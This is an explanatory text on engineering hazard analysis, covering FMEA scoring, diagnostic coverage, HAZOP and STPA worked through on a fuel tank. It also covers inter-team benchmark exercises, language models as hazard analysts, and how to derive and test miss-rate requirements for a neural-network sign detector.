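Two failures can have the same product and very different consequences, as in an example from Quality Digest (2020):

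| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could kill, but checks usually catch it | 10 | 8 | 3 | 240 |
| Causes a minor annoyance, but checks almost never catch it | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

The first failure may kill one of the few customers it reaches, while the second will reach far more customers but hardly bother most of them. A team that works down the list by number has no reason to deal with the first failure before the second.

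Multiplying the ratings is doubtful because they are ranks. A failure rated 8 for occurrence is more frequent than one rated 4, but not necessarily twice as frequent. The thousand possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different products, so dissimilar failures often tie.

According to Quality Digest, the older rules already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number. A manufacturer that followed the rules would have looked at the lethal failure in the table, but it could still have ranked less severe failures in the wrong order.

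In 2019 the US Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and the German car industry association VDA published a joint handbook that replaced the product of the severity, occurrence and detection ratings with a lookup table. The table gives each of the thousand combinations of ratings a high, medium or low action priority, with severity given the most weight, then occurrence, then detection (AIAG and VDA, 2019), so the lethal failure ranks above the annoying one. When the priority is high, the team has to recommend an improvement or document why the existing controls are good enough, according to *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a guide from Relyence, which sells FMEA software. The scheme still relies on the team's ratings, so a team that underestimates how often a failure occurs can give it too low a priority.

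"Detection" also has two meanings, which makes latent failures harder to rate. In the military table it means an operator notices the failure in service, while in a car manufacturer's design FMEA it means engineers find the problem before the product goes on sale. A warning circuit could get an excellent detection rating because the factory tests it thoroughly, even though a driver would have no way of knowing if it failed three years later.

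A supplement to the handbook, FMEA-MSR (monitoring and system response), covers this second situation. The team rates how often the fault arises in customers' use and how well the vehicle would detect and respond to it. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025) still refers to the 2019 edition for this method. It also warns that FMEA-MSR covers only known and defined operating states, so the ratings omit any state that nobody specified.

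### How much do self-tests catch?

Many modern devices test themselves continuously. Engineers measure these tests by their diagnostic coverage, the fraction of dangerous failures they detect. The fraction is weighted by failure rate, so a test that catches one common failure can raise coverage more than tests that catch several rare ones.

Suppose the owner of the tank replaces the float switch with an electronic sensor that checks itself every few seconds:

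| Dangerous failure | Rate per million hours | Detected by self-test | Hidden failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics freeze | 1.2 | 99% | 0.012 |
| Cable breaks | 0.5 | 100% | 0 |
| Residue coats the probe | 0.3 | 0% | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 84% | 0.312 |

With a yearly proof test and no self-test, the sensor would have a 0.0088 chance of failing when needed. With a self-test that detects 84% of failures, the hidden failures contribute about 0.0014, provided that an alarm prompts someone to repair the detected ones quickly. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from residue on the probe. If residue causes failures twice as often as the engineers assumed, the self-test's coverage falls to 73% and the risk from hidden failures nearly doubles.

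Engineers call this kind of table a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). Car manufacturers use it to calculate the latent fault metric in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Roughly, the metric is the percentage of hardware failures, among those not dangerous by themselves, that do not stay hidden. VDA considers the method of very limited use for pure software, which has no reliable failure rates.

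### What a table with one failure per row leaves out

A system with 1,000 failure modes has 499,500 possible pairs, so nobody fills in a row for each. The military rule makes the work more manageable. If only 50 of the failures are undetectable, about 49,000 pairs include at least one of them, and many of those pairs involve unrelated parts. But the rule goes no further than a second failure. An accident that needs two hidden failures and a third event can still be missing from the table, and a fault tree makes it easier to find.

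Shared causes are also easy to miss because each part has its own row. The gauge row lists the switch as the safeguard, and the switch row lists the gauge. If a technician sets both from the same wrong drawing, each row still looks safe because it assumes the other part works. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (Shefa and Topcu, 2025) concludes that traditional FMEA is poorly suited to failures caused by unforeseen interactions between components.

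Younus and colleagues list further problems. Teams usually find failure modes by brainstorming, so the result depends on who takes part. For a new technology with no history of failures, much of the table is speculation. The documents also go out of date as the design changes, and companies often treat them as paperwork to satisfy a customer or auditor.

The 1980 standard excluded software. Teams now apply FMEA to software functions by looking for logic errors, such as a faulty change of state or an incomplete requirement. VDA, one of the two organisations behind the FMEA handbook, has a guide that covers software, including AI models, but it acknowledges there that the latest version of FMEA has limitations in dealing with risks caused by software.

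### HAZOP

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team examines how a process might deviate from its intended operation. Chemical companies developed the method in the 1970s (Neurohr, Saager et al., 2025, *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*). The team takes one section of the plant at a time and combines guidewords such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than" with quantities such as flow, pressure and composition. For the tank's inlet pipe, "more flow" prompts the team to consider fuel arriving faster than planned, and "other than diesel" prompts them to consider a different liquid. They record each deviation's possible causes and consequences and the protection already in place. The guidewords make it harder to overlook an obvious question, but VDA notes that a HAZOP does not rate the risks it finds, has limited ability to detect problems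 caused by interactions between components, and depends heavily on the experience of the moderator and participants.

### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding dangerous commands, whether or not anything has broken. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the four-step method with John Thomas. Analysts treat the system as a set of controllers, which may be people, computers or organisations, and examine the commands these controllers give and the feedback they receive.

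**1. Losses and hazards.** The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, which for the tank are deaths or injuries, damage to the site and pollution. They then name the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses, such as fuel rising above the 10-metre rim or pressure in the inlet pipe exceeding what the pipe can stand.

**2. Control structure.** Next they draw a diagram of who or what controls the process:

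- The terminal's managers decide which fuel the tank will hold and arrange deliveries with the pipeline company.
- The pipeline company sets the flow rate.
- The operator starts each delivery and watches the level and the alarms.
- The controller stops the pump, using the level reading from the gauge.
- The float switch closes the valve and responds only to fuel at its own height.

An FMEA of the equipment would normally include only the last two of these, along with the gauge, the pump and the valve.

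**3. Unsafe control actions.** The analysts take every command in the diagram and consider four ways in which it could be dangerous. For the command to close the shut-off valve, they might write:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example for the tank |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The valve stays open and fuel rises above the rim |
| Giving it creates a hazard | The valve slams shut against full flow and the pressure in the pipe surges |
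| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The valve begins to close when there is too little room left in the tank |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The valve reopens while the pump is still running |

**4. Loss scenarios.** The last step is to explain how each unsafe command could occur. Analysts look for broken parts, a controller whose model of the process is wrong, missing or misleading feedback, and conditions the designers never planned for. VDA describes this step slightly differently, as writing safety requirements that would prevent each unsafe command, but analysts need some idea of the causes to write useful requirements.

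The analysts might find that the valve could close late if the terminal's managers decide to store petrol in the tank instead of diesel. The gauge still converts pressure into level using the density of diesel, about 840 kilograms per cubic metre, but petrol's density is only about 740. When petrol reaches the rim at 10 metres, the gauge will read 8.8. The controller stops the pump only when the gauge reads 9 metres, so the pump keeps running.

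The float switch responds correctly at 9.5 metres and the valve starts to close. It closes over two minutes because the designers wanted to avoid a pressure surge. The last half-metre of the tank holds 20 cubic metres. If the flow falls steadily as the valve closes, diesel arriving at the previous rate of 10 cubic metres a minute would have added about 10 cubic metres. The petrol comes from another pipeline at 24 cubic metres a minute, so about 24 cubic metres enter and about four spill over the rim.

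The gauge, controller, switch and valve all worked as specified, so a proof test the day before would have found nothing wrong. One management decision was the common cause that defeated both protections.

Other methods could have found parts of this scenario. An FMEA team might have listed a wrong density setting as a cause of low readings, but it would probably have counted the float switch as protection against them. A HAZOP team would have considered both a different liquid and a higher flow, but perhaps separately. STPA adds a diagram showing that the same people make both changes. The analysts can then require that nobody change the fuel or the flow rate until an engineer has recalculated the density setting and the height of the switch. At 24 cubic metres a minute, the level rises 0.6 metres while the valve closes, so the switch would have to sit below 9.4 metres.

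### Leveson's argument about control

Leveson developed STPA from an accident model called STAMP (systems-theoretic accident model and processes). Older accident models treat an accident as a chain of events in which one failure leads to another. On that view, engineers can prevent accidents by making parts more reliable or adding barriers that break the chain.

Leveson argues that this approach confuses reliability with safety. The equipment in the petrol scenario was reliable, but the tank still overflowed. A valve that often closes when it shouldn't is unreliable, but it may be safe. The difference matters most for software, which follows its instructions exactly. In her view, the software in an accident usually did what its designers specified, but the requirements were wrong or incomplete for the situation.

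One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most probable cause was that the legs jolted as they unfolded during the descent and briefly triggered the sensors meant to detect the ground. The software treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres up. Some jolting of the sensors was normal, and the software followed its instructions. The mistake was in how the two worked together, so an engineer who examined either one alone could have missed it.

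Leveson concludes that safety is a control problem. Any dangerous system must stay within limits, such as keeping the fuel below the rim, and controllers at every level have to enforce them. Accidents happen when that control is inadequate, often because a controller's model of the process no longer matches reality. The tank's controller, for example, used a density value that was no longer correct. Managers and regulators are controllers too, and their models of the plant can be just as outdated. In this view, a broken part is one of several reasons why control might fail.

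The argument is convincing as a reason to look beyond broken parts, but it is harder to test as a claim that inadequate control causes more accidents than component failure does. STAMP can describe almost any accident as inadequate control, including one that begins with a broken valve, because somebody could have installed a second valve or inspected the first more often. If every accident fits the theory, we can't confirm it by counting accidents. It would be more useful to know whether analysts who use STPA find dangers that they would miss with an FMEA, and researchers have begun to compare the two.

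Some evidence suggests that analysts turn to STPA when a system depends on communication between people and machines. Neurohr and colleagues cite a review of hazard studies of automated ships in which STPA was the only method analysts had applied with explicit attention to the link between the ship and its remote operators on shore. This is evidence of what the analysts thought STPA was suited to, but it doesn't measure how many hazards they found with it.

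### Objections to STPA

STPA yields no probabilities. It can show that a wrong density setting and a high flow rate would cause an overflow, but not whether to expect one every ten years or every ten thousand. If the plant's owner has money for only a better gauge or more frequent tests of the switch, STPA gives no basis for comparing them. It also can't show that an aircraft meets the FAA's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Supporters can reply that a probability would be misleading, because nobody knows how to calculate the rate of design errors. That is a fair answer for the software and for the managers' decision to switch to petrol. It is less persuasive for the valve, which has a measurable failure rate that the owner needs to set the test schedule, so in practice the owner would want both analyses.

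Critics also say that STPA has no clear stopping rule. VDA's guide says to continue an FMEA until the team has assessed every relevant function and no unmanaged risk could endanger the system requirements. On when to end an STPA, it says only that analysts can apply the method at different levels. The third step does have a natural end, since ten commands with four possible problems each give forty cases. But each case can have any number of causes, and each cause has causes of its own. The analysts could ask why the managers did not tell the engineers about the petrol, why the company had no procedure for such changes, and why the regulator never noticed. At some point they have to decide that further answers would not change the design. The FMEA rule is also less definite than it sounds, because the team decides which functions are relevant. VDA warns that FMEA does not guarantee completeness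 either.

The result also depends on the analysts, starting with what they include in the control diagram. If they leave out the pipeline company because it is outside the site fence, they will probably assume that the flow rate is fixed and miss the overflow. VDA recommends a team from several disciplines and rates the effort as medium to high. Shefa and Topcu note that FMEA also depends on the analyst, as do Younus and colleagues. FMEA analysts can at least check their table against the parts list for omissions, but there is no equivalent list of all the people and organisations whose decisions might affect a tank.

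## Studies of whether analysts find the hazards

The results of fault trees, FMEA and STPA depend on who does the analysis. Researchers can measure how much by giving several teams the same system and comparing their answers. They began doing this with nuclear plants in the 1980s and have recently given similar tasks to language models. Checking whether the answers are complete is much harder, because nobody has a full list of a plant's hazards.

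### Several teams, one plant

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran four of the early exercises. They covered system reliability, common-cause failure, human reliability and the modelling of accident sequences (Poucet, 1991, *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*). Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the human reliability exercise (Poucet, 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*).

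In the exercise on common-cause failure, ten teams analysed the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde nuclear power station in Germany, according to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987). Such a system supplies water to the steam generators when the normal supply fails. It is usually on standby, so many of its failures can be latent. One participant's report, *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), notes that analysts often have to borrow failure records from systems with a different number of duplicate parts, and that two kinds of error in doing so lead to extremely pessimistic results. For instance, an event that disabled both pumps at a plant with two would not necessarily disable all four at a plant with four.

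The teams in the exercise on system reliability were overconfident. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) point out in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* that each team's error range was significantly narrower than the spread of the teams' estimates. Suppose one team estimates that a system fails once in 30,000 demands, another estimates once in 1,000, and both claim to be right to within a factor of three. Their ranges do not overlap, so at least one team is wrong.

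Lauridsen and colleagues reported on a later exercise that the Joint Research Centre and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory coordinated from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams from six European countries analysed an ammonia store that supplies a fertiliser factory. The site had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. All the teams worked from the same documents and had one chance to visit the site.

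Some teams looked for hazards by working back from an accident, while others started from process deviations or went through checklists. Their lists differed substantially in detail, but Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that every team had found the most important hazardous events. This is encouraging, but the organisers compared the teams' own reports, so they could not detect an event that all seven missed. The exercise also left out detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, which real analysts have to include.

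Most teams shortened their lists by dropping the scenarios with the mildest consequences, however frequent they were. This rule makes sense for complete accident scenarios, but if applied to single failures it would discard latent ones such as the failed float switch on the fuel tank.

### Where the numbers came apart

Six of the teams then estimated how often each of eleven accidents would happen. These are some of their results:

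| Accident | Lowest estimate per year | Highest estimate per year | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 4-inch pipe breaks | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 12 |
| A pressurised tank ruptures | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 26 |
| The refrigerated tank ruptures | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 |
| The ship unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,400 |
| A 10-inch pipe ruptures | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 |
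| The truck unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 |

For the truck unloading arm, one team estimated an accident every 270 years and another every 6.7 million years. Across all eleven accidents, the median ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest was about 150.

Lauridsen and colleagues thought it impossible to divide this spread cleanly between data and modelling, because the teams had included different events in their models. For a single pipe, however, their record of the teams' assumptions makes a rough division possible. Here are four of the estimates for the 10-inch pipe:

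| Team | Length of pipe analysed | Time in use per year | Failures per metre per year | Estimated ruptures per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 m | 20 hours | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 800 m | All year | 8.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 900 m | All year | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10 m | 8,000 hours | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, plus damage from outside | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Team 7's estimate is about 8,500 times team 4's. The failure rates, which are the only statistical data in the calculation, account for a factor of two, the length of pipe for a factor of nine, and the hours of use for a factor of about 440. Asking the plant about the pipe length and hours of use might have brought the estimates closer together, whereas better failure statistics would have made almost no difference.

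Team 3 analysed the shortest length of pipe but got the highest figure because it included damage from external impacts, which accounted for most of its result. A team that left out this cause could not have discovered it by adjusting its other numbers.

Two teams took their rupture rate for the refrigerated tank from the same source, yet their figures differed by a factor of fifty. One team had described it as a tank with a protective outer shell and the other as a full-containment tank, which probably explains much of the difference.

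The teams agreed better on which accidents were more likely than others. Four of the six ranked the ship unloading arm first. Lauridsen and colleagues report that all the teams considered the rupture of a truck's tank the least likely accident, but in their figures, team 4 gave the 10-inch pipe a lower frequency. The general agreement can help a plant owner decide what to fix first, but it is less useful to a regulator who has to decide whether the plant meets a numerical limit.

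The seventh team counted how many independent events would have to coincide to cause each accident, rather than estimating frequencies. It ranked accidents involving the truck's tank among the most likely and those involving the ship unloading arm among the least likely, almost the reverse of the other teams' order. The count doesn't reflect how often each event happens, so an accident that requires one very rare event can be less likely than one that requires three common events, even though the count suggests the opposite. The method also treats a protective device as a barrier even if it has already failed unnoticed.

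Rae, McDermid and Alexander argue in *The science and superstition of quantitative risk assessment* (2012) that public faith in calculated risks rests on logical reasoning without empirical support. Their later paper, *Fixing the cracks in the crystal ball* (2014), argues that blaming bad figures on badly done analyses helps only if somebody can recognise the flaws in a particular analysis. The ammonia exercise supports this point, because a reader who had only one team's report would have had little reason to suspect that another competent team would reach a figure thousands of times higher.

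### FMEA against STPA

When a study compares methods, one may appear better only because of the analysts who used it. Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same forward collision avoidance system, which helps a car avoid hitting something ahead of it, and published the comparison in 2019. They concluded that the two methods gave similar results. This is only weak evidence against the claim that STPA finds far more than FMEA, because it comes from a single case study. The study also can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analysts, and the seven teams' analyses of the ammonia store show how much analysts can differ.

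A blind trial gives a firmer reference answer because the organisers already know the system's flaw, often from an accident it caused. They test whether analysts who have not heard about the flaw can find it. Leveson and Thomas write in their *STPA Handbook* (2018) that in some comparisons of this kind only STPA found the cause of the accident. This is the best sort of evidence for STPA, but it covers a few cases and comes from the people who developed the method.

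A trial with one known flaw can produce only a hit or a miss, so a method that finds half of all such flaws would pass half of these trials. A trial with ten flaws would still provide limited evidence, because a team that misses a quarter of them on average would find all ten about one time in eighteen. Known flaws may also be easier to find than those that remain, since somebody has already found them.

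Other comparisons involve no analysts. Shefa and Topcu used published descriptions to compare FMEA with functional hazard analysis, which starts from what each function is supposed to do, and with functional failure identification and propagation (FFIP), a newer method that simulates how a fault spreads through a design. They consider FFIP better at handling multiple failures because of this simulation. Their comparison is a reasonable guide to what each method is designed to do, but an engineer using FFIP could still leave an important connection out of the simulation.

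### Language models as analysts

Language models can produce long lists of hazards quickly. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help apply a modified form of STPA to an app that recommends hiking trails. They started with 20 groups of people the app might affect and identified 145 possible losses. From those losses they obtained 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50 distinct ones with the model's help. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

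The reduction from 1,159 to 50 shows that a raw count means little. Hong and colleagues say the list included many hazards they would not otherwise have anticipated, such as the app recommending trails during dangerous conditions. Because they were illustrating a proposal, they had no independent list of hazards for comparison and judged for themselves whether the results were useful. The example shows that a model can prompt people to think more widely. It does not provide a miss rate or test the search for latent failures in equipment, since a trail app has no parts such as valves or standby pumps that could fail silently.

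*JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can find the faults behind a breakdown, given the symptom and a fault tree in text form. The model can ask a simulated user about one fault at a time or propose a repair. The simulated user, itself a trained language model, gives vague replies and corrects an earlier statement partway through the conversation. The tested model passes only if the faults it finally confirms match the correct set exactly.

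The benchmark has 3,130 cases, averaging about 41 turns each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, solving 53.76%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did best among the open models, with 41.40%. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor planning. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

A high score would show that a model can help a mechanic follow an existing fault tree, which is a different task from drawing one. The correct answers all come from the benchmark's 126 trees. Human experts wrote three trees as examples, two language models drafted the other 123, and experts reviewed the drafts. If a tree omits a possible cause, a model gets no credit for identifying it.

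Generating hazards for aviation is closer to an analyst's real work. In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) used three small language models to generate scenarios that would lead to a given outcome, such as a diversion or an emergency landing. Each scenario had to include a short narrative and contributing factors, such as the weather, the phase of flight and any failed components. The researchers drew on 9,964 reports from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential accounts of incidents from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. They set aside 1,993 reports for testing.

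A program first checked whether each scenario followed the required format, used permitted values and led to the requested outcome. In the setup the researchers chose as the best overall, 13% of the scenarios failed these checks. The program then compared each valid scenario's factors with those of the most similar report in the test set. If a scenario lists icing, night and a failed flight computer, and the report lists icing, night and a communication breakdown, they share two of the four distinct factors, so the distance between them is 0.5. The average distance in the chosen setup was 0.54, which was better than for random combinations of factors and statistically no different from the result for specialised search programs.

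Mascia and colleagues acknowledge that a scenario unlike any report in the test set may still be plausible, and they want qualified analysts to review everything the system produces. But the measure is poorly suited to rare latent failures, because a scenario scores well by resembling something that has already happened. People can also report only what they notice, so a monitor that failed silently and was working again after the next overhaul may never appear in a pilot's report.

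The same difficulty is more explicit in a second version of the system, which uses a search program to pick the contributing factors and has the language model write only the narrative. This eliminated the invalid answers, but the search favours combinations of causes that have precedents in the reports. With two causes, the highest plausibility score is 2. Suppose the reports include controller failures that led to a particular outcome, but no dead monitors. A scenario that combines a controller failure with a dead monitor would score 0.5, although this is exactly the combination a safety analyst should worry about. The researchers distinguish this score from a probability, and they use "novel" to mean a new combination of factors, not an unknown kind of failure.

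### Hazards that everyone misses

The overlap between analysts' lists might be used to estimate how many hazards they all missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing some fish and checking what fraction of a later catch is marked. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards at a plant, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The first team found 24 of the second team's 30, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the hazards, the plant has about 50. The two teams together found 46, so about four would remain unfound.

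The calculation works only if the teams search independently and all the hazards are about equally easy to find. Rare latent hazards are likely to violate the second condition because they depend on hidden failures and unusual combinations. Suppose the plant has another ten hazards that neither team could find. The lists would still contain 40 and 30 items with 24 in common, so the estimate would remain 50, although the true total would be 60.

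Counting also gives every hazard the same weight. A team that finds 49 of 50 hazards scores 98%, even if the one it missed would kill everyone on the site.

The teams at the ammonia store did not search independently in this sense, because they shared the same drawings, the same answers from the staff and a set of agreed assumptions. Sharing these made their results easier to compare. But if the drawings had shown a relief valve that the builders never installed, all seven teams could have counted on it and agreed perfectly, and an eighth team using the same drawings would probably have agreed with them.

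## Fault trees and failure-mode tables with a learned component

Engineers who use fault trees and failure-mode tables assume that a part works when new and may break later. But a neural network can be wrong from its first day in service without anything breaking, because nobody writes its rules directly. Instead, engineers give a training program many examples, such as photographs labeled "sign" or "no sign", and the program adjusts a large set of numbers until the network's answers match most of the labels.

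Suppose a neural network on a taxiing aircraft looks for No Entry signs in camera images. If its weights stay fixed after training, the same image always produces the same answer. A network that misses a snow-covered sign in one image will miss it in that image every time, on every aircraft that carries a copy. As with a design error, a proof test would not reveal this performance insufficiency and replacing the unit would not fix it, so the formula λT/2 does not apply.

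Engineers can still define a failure probability, but it has to come from the inputs. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, adds up the probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ P(x) × w(x)

Here P(x) is how often the input x occurs in use, and w(x) is 1 if the network is wrong about x and 0 if it is right. The only random element is which scenes the aircraft encounters.

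The result can therefore change while the software stays the same. If the network misses a sign in half of foggy images and 5% of clear ones, its failure probability is 5.9% at an airport that is foggy 2% of the time and 14% at one that is foggy 20% of the time.

Engineers also have to choose which conditions to include. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) estimates how often a neural network fails to find a runway in simulated images. The images vary in approach angle, from 1 to 7 degrees, and distance to the runway, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. Records of real flights can show how often each combination occurs. But a probability based only on angle and distance gives little information about failures in low sun or rain, so engineers would have to add those conditions too.

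### From a safety objective to a miss rate

Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, shows how to turn a limit for a whole system into a requirement for a network. His example is an alert for pilots taxiing towards a prohibited area. A camera films the scene ahead, a network detects No Entry signs in each image, and a simple program checks whether there are enough detections to confirm a sign.

The pilots still have to watch for signs themselves, so the safety assessment rates a failure of the alert as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. In the fault tree, the learned component's share of that limit is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight passes two of these signs, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000. He follows normal practice in leaving errors in the conventional software out of the tree, but departs from it by including the network's errors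 as a basic event with a probability.

When the aircraft taxis at 30 knots, about 15 metres per second, the system has about 1.2 seconds to find a sign. The camera has to pick up the sign from no more than 85 metres away, and the aircraft covers 46 of those metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 while braking. The network examines 12 images, and the program confirms the sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection.

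The alert therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more images. If it misses each image independently with probability p, the chance of this is:

P(no alert) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The formula gives these results:

| Chance of missing the sign in one image | Chance of no alert | Against the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
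|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 400 times below |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | A quarter |
| 0.124 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Equal |
| 0.2 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | Twenty times above |

Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image. A network that misses one image in ten can meet the limit of one missed sign in 5,000, and the whole improvement comes from combining the 12 answers.

The choice of formula also affects which miss rates are acceptable. Pai adapted the example from a 2024 paper by Konstantin Dmitriev and colleagues, who used a Poisson distribution and accepted a miss rate of 0.19 with 5 detections out of 12. The formula above gives a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ for those values, twice the limit.

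The next step is to work out how many test images would show that the miss rate is low enough. Pai uses a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here n is the number of images, ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured miss rate and the true one, and δ is the chance of exceeding that gap. The required rate of 0.1 is 0.024 below the rate at which the alert would just meet its limit. Pai sets ε to half of this difference, 0.012, and δ to one in a thousand. These values require 26,393 images, and halving ε would quadruple that number.

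The inequality holds for any distribution of inputs, so Pai calls the number pessimistic and expects that other methods could justify fewer images. But the images have to be independent and represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, so ten thousand frames from one sunny afternoon would not count as ten thousand samples.

### Twelve images of the same sign

The calculation for the alert also assumes independence, which is clearly false here because the 12 images show one sign, in the same light, within about a second. If snow hides the sign in the first image, it almost certainly hides it in the twelfth.

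Suppose the network never recognises one sign in 1,000 and misses all other signs in 10% of images. The average miss rate rises only slightly:

0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.1009

However, the alert now fails on at least one in 1,000 signs, five times the limit. The formula that assumes independent failures gives about one in 19,000.

A test on single images would probably not reveal the problem. Among 26,393 independent images, we would expect about 26 to show signs that the network never recognises and more than 2,600 to be ordinary misses. If the network missed the other signs in only 9.5% of images, its average miss rate would be 9.6% and it would very probably pass, although the alert would still fail for one sign in 1,000.

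This can happen even if there is no sign that the network always misses. Suppose 2% of signs are in fog, and the network misses half of the images of those signs and 9.2% of the images of the others. The average miss rate is then 0.1, as required. But in fog the chance of missing at least 7 of 12 images is 39%, so the overall failure probability is about 0.008, nearly forty times the limit.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. He defends assuming independence to set requirements, but says that engineers must verify those requirements by testing the finished component on realistic, correlated sequences. One of his requirements is that the component as a whole miss fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs. Both of the networks above would violate it. To confirm with 95% confidence that a component meets it, engineers would need about 15,000 separate encounters with signs and no missed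 alert.

This is a sound defence of the method as a whole, but nearly all the evidence about the alert then comes from the test on whole sequences. A manufacturer that met only the per-image requirements would have shown very little about the alert.

Pai also argues that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and a network that is always wrong, so requirements based on them represent the worst that is tolerable. This argument is less convincing, because the network in the foggy example has the same average miss rate as one with random errors but is much more dangerous.

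Pai states other limits of the example. It assumes that the camera works and that nothing else at the airport looks like a No Entry sign. It covers only missed signs, so he considers the present requirements too optimistic until he adds false alarms and wrong classifications. The probability holds only while the distribution of inputs stays the same, and the miss rate may drift if an airport changes its signs or an airline starts flying to places with different weather.

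### Failure-mode tables for the training process

An engineer doing an ordinary FMEA would find little to list inside a neural network, because none of the network's millions of parameters has a function of its own whose loss would have a recognisable effect. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) instead applies the method to the process that produces the network. The paper comes from Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and the safety assessment company TÜV Rheinland.

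Their template follows machine learning through eleven steps, beginning with requests for data and the collection of that data. At each step the team asks what could go wrong and how it would affect safety. Schmitt and colleagues want the table to help developers identify and rank risks, and to let safety reviewers see them. For the braking alert, two rows might look like this:

| Step | What could go wrong | Effect on the network | Effect on the aircraft | How the team could find it |
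|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting images | Nobody photographs signs under snow | Misses these signs in most or all images | No alert at snowy airports | Compare the weather in the images with the weather in the operating domain |
| Labelling images | The labellers mark signs seen from a sharp angle as "no sign" | Learns to ignore signs at that angle | No alert on curved taxiways | Have somebody else label a sample under different instructions |

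Both mistakes can stay hidden during testing. If the engineers set aside some of the collected images for testing, those images will contain no snow either. A labelling mistake can be worse, because the test may count the network's errors as correct.

Suppose the test set contains 1,000 images of signs and the labellers marked 30 of them as "no sign" because of the angle. The network misses all 30, along with 80 of the other 970. The measured miss rate is 80 out of 970, or 8.2%, which meets the 10% requirement, but the true rate is 110 out of 1,000, or 11%. The labelling instructions are a common cause of failure in both the training and the test.

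A useful table would therefore record whether a check exists and whether it depends on the same people, images or instructions as the work it is supposed to check.

Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026), who developed the method, draw on experience of using it in the car industry, aerospace, industrial robotics and defence in *The ML FMEA in Action*. They conclude that it has matured into a practical set of tools, partly through open-source collaboration, and emphasise that each field needs its own adaptation. For instance, a truck developer's list of data problems would probably include roadworks and pedestrians, and a robot developer's would include reflective metal parts.

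This suggests that engineers can use the method in several industries. But several of the same people developed it, and a practical method may not be thorough. To learn whether it prevents dangerous gaps, researchers would have to give the same flawed dataset to teams with and without the table and count the flaws each team found. The table also shares FMEA's oldest weakness, which is that it omits any hazard the team doesn't think of, such as snow.

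### How an error becomes dangerous

A table of training mistakes explains why a network might be wrong, but some wrong answers are harmless, such as a missed sign when the pilots have already stopped. Smith, Denney and Pai's *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (2020) proposes sorting hazard contribution modes, its term for the ways a learned component can contribute to a dangerous state of the whole system.

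For the braking alert, an analyst could start with the following:

- The network misses a sign while the pilots are distracted, and the aircraft enters a prohibited area.
- It detects a sign that isn't there, and the pilots brake hard in front of another aircraft.
- It detects the sign, but the sixth detection comes too late for the pilots to stop.
- It gives false alarms so often that the pilots stop paying attention to the alert.

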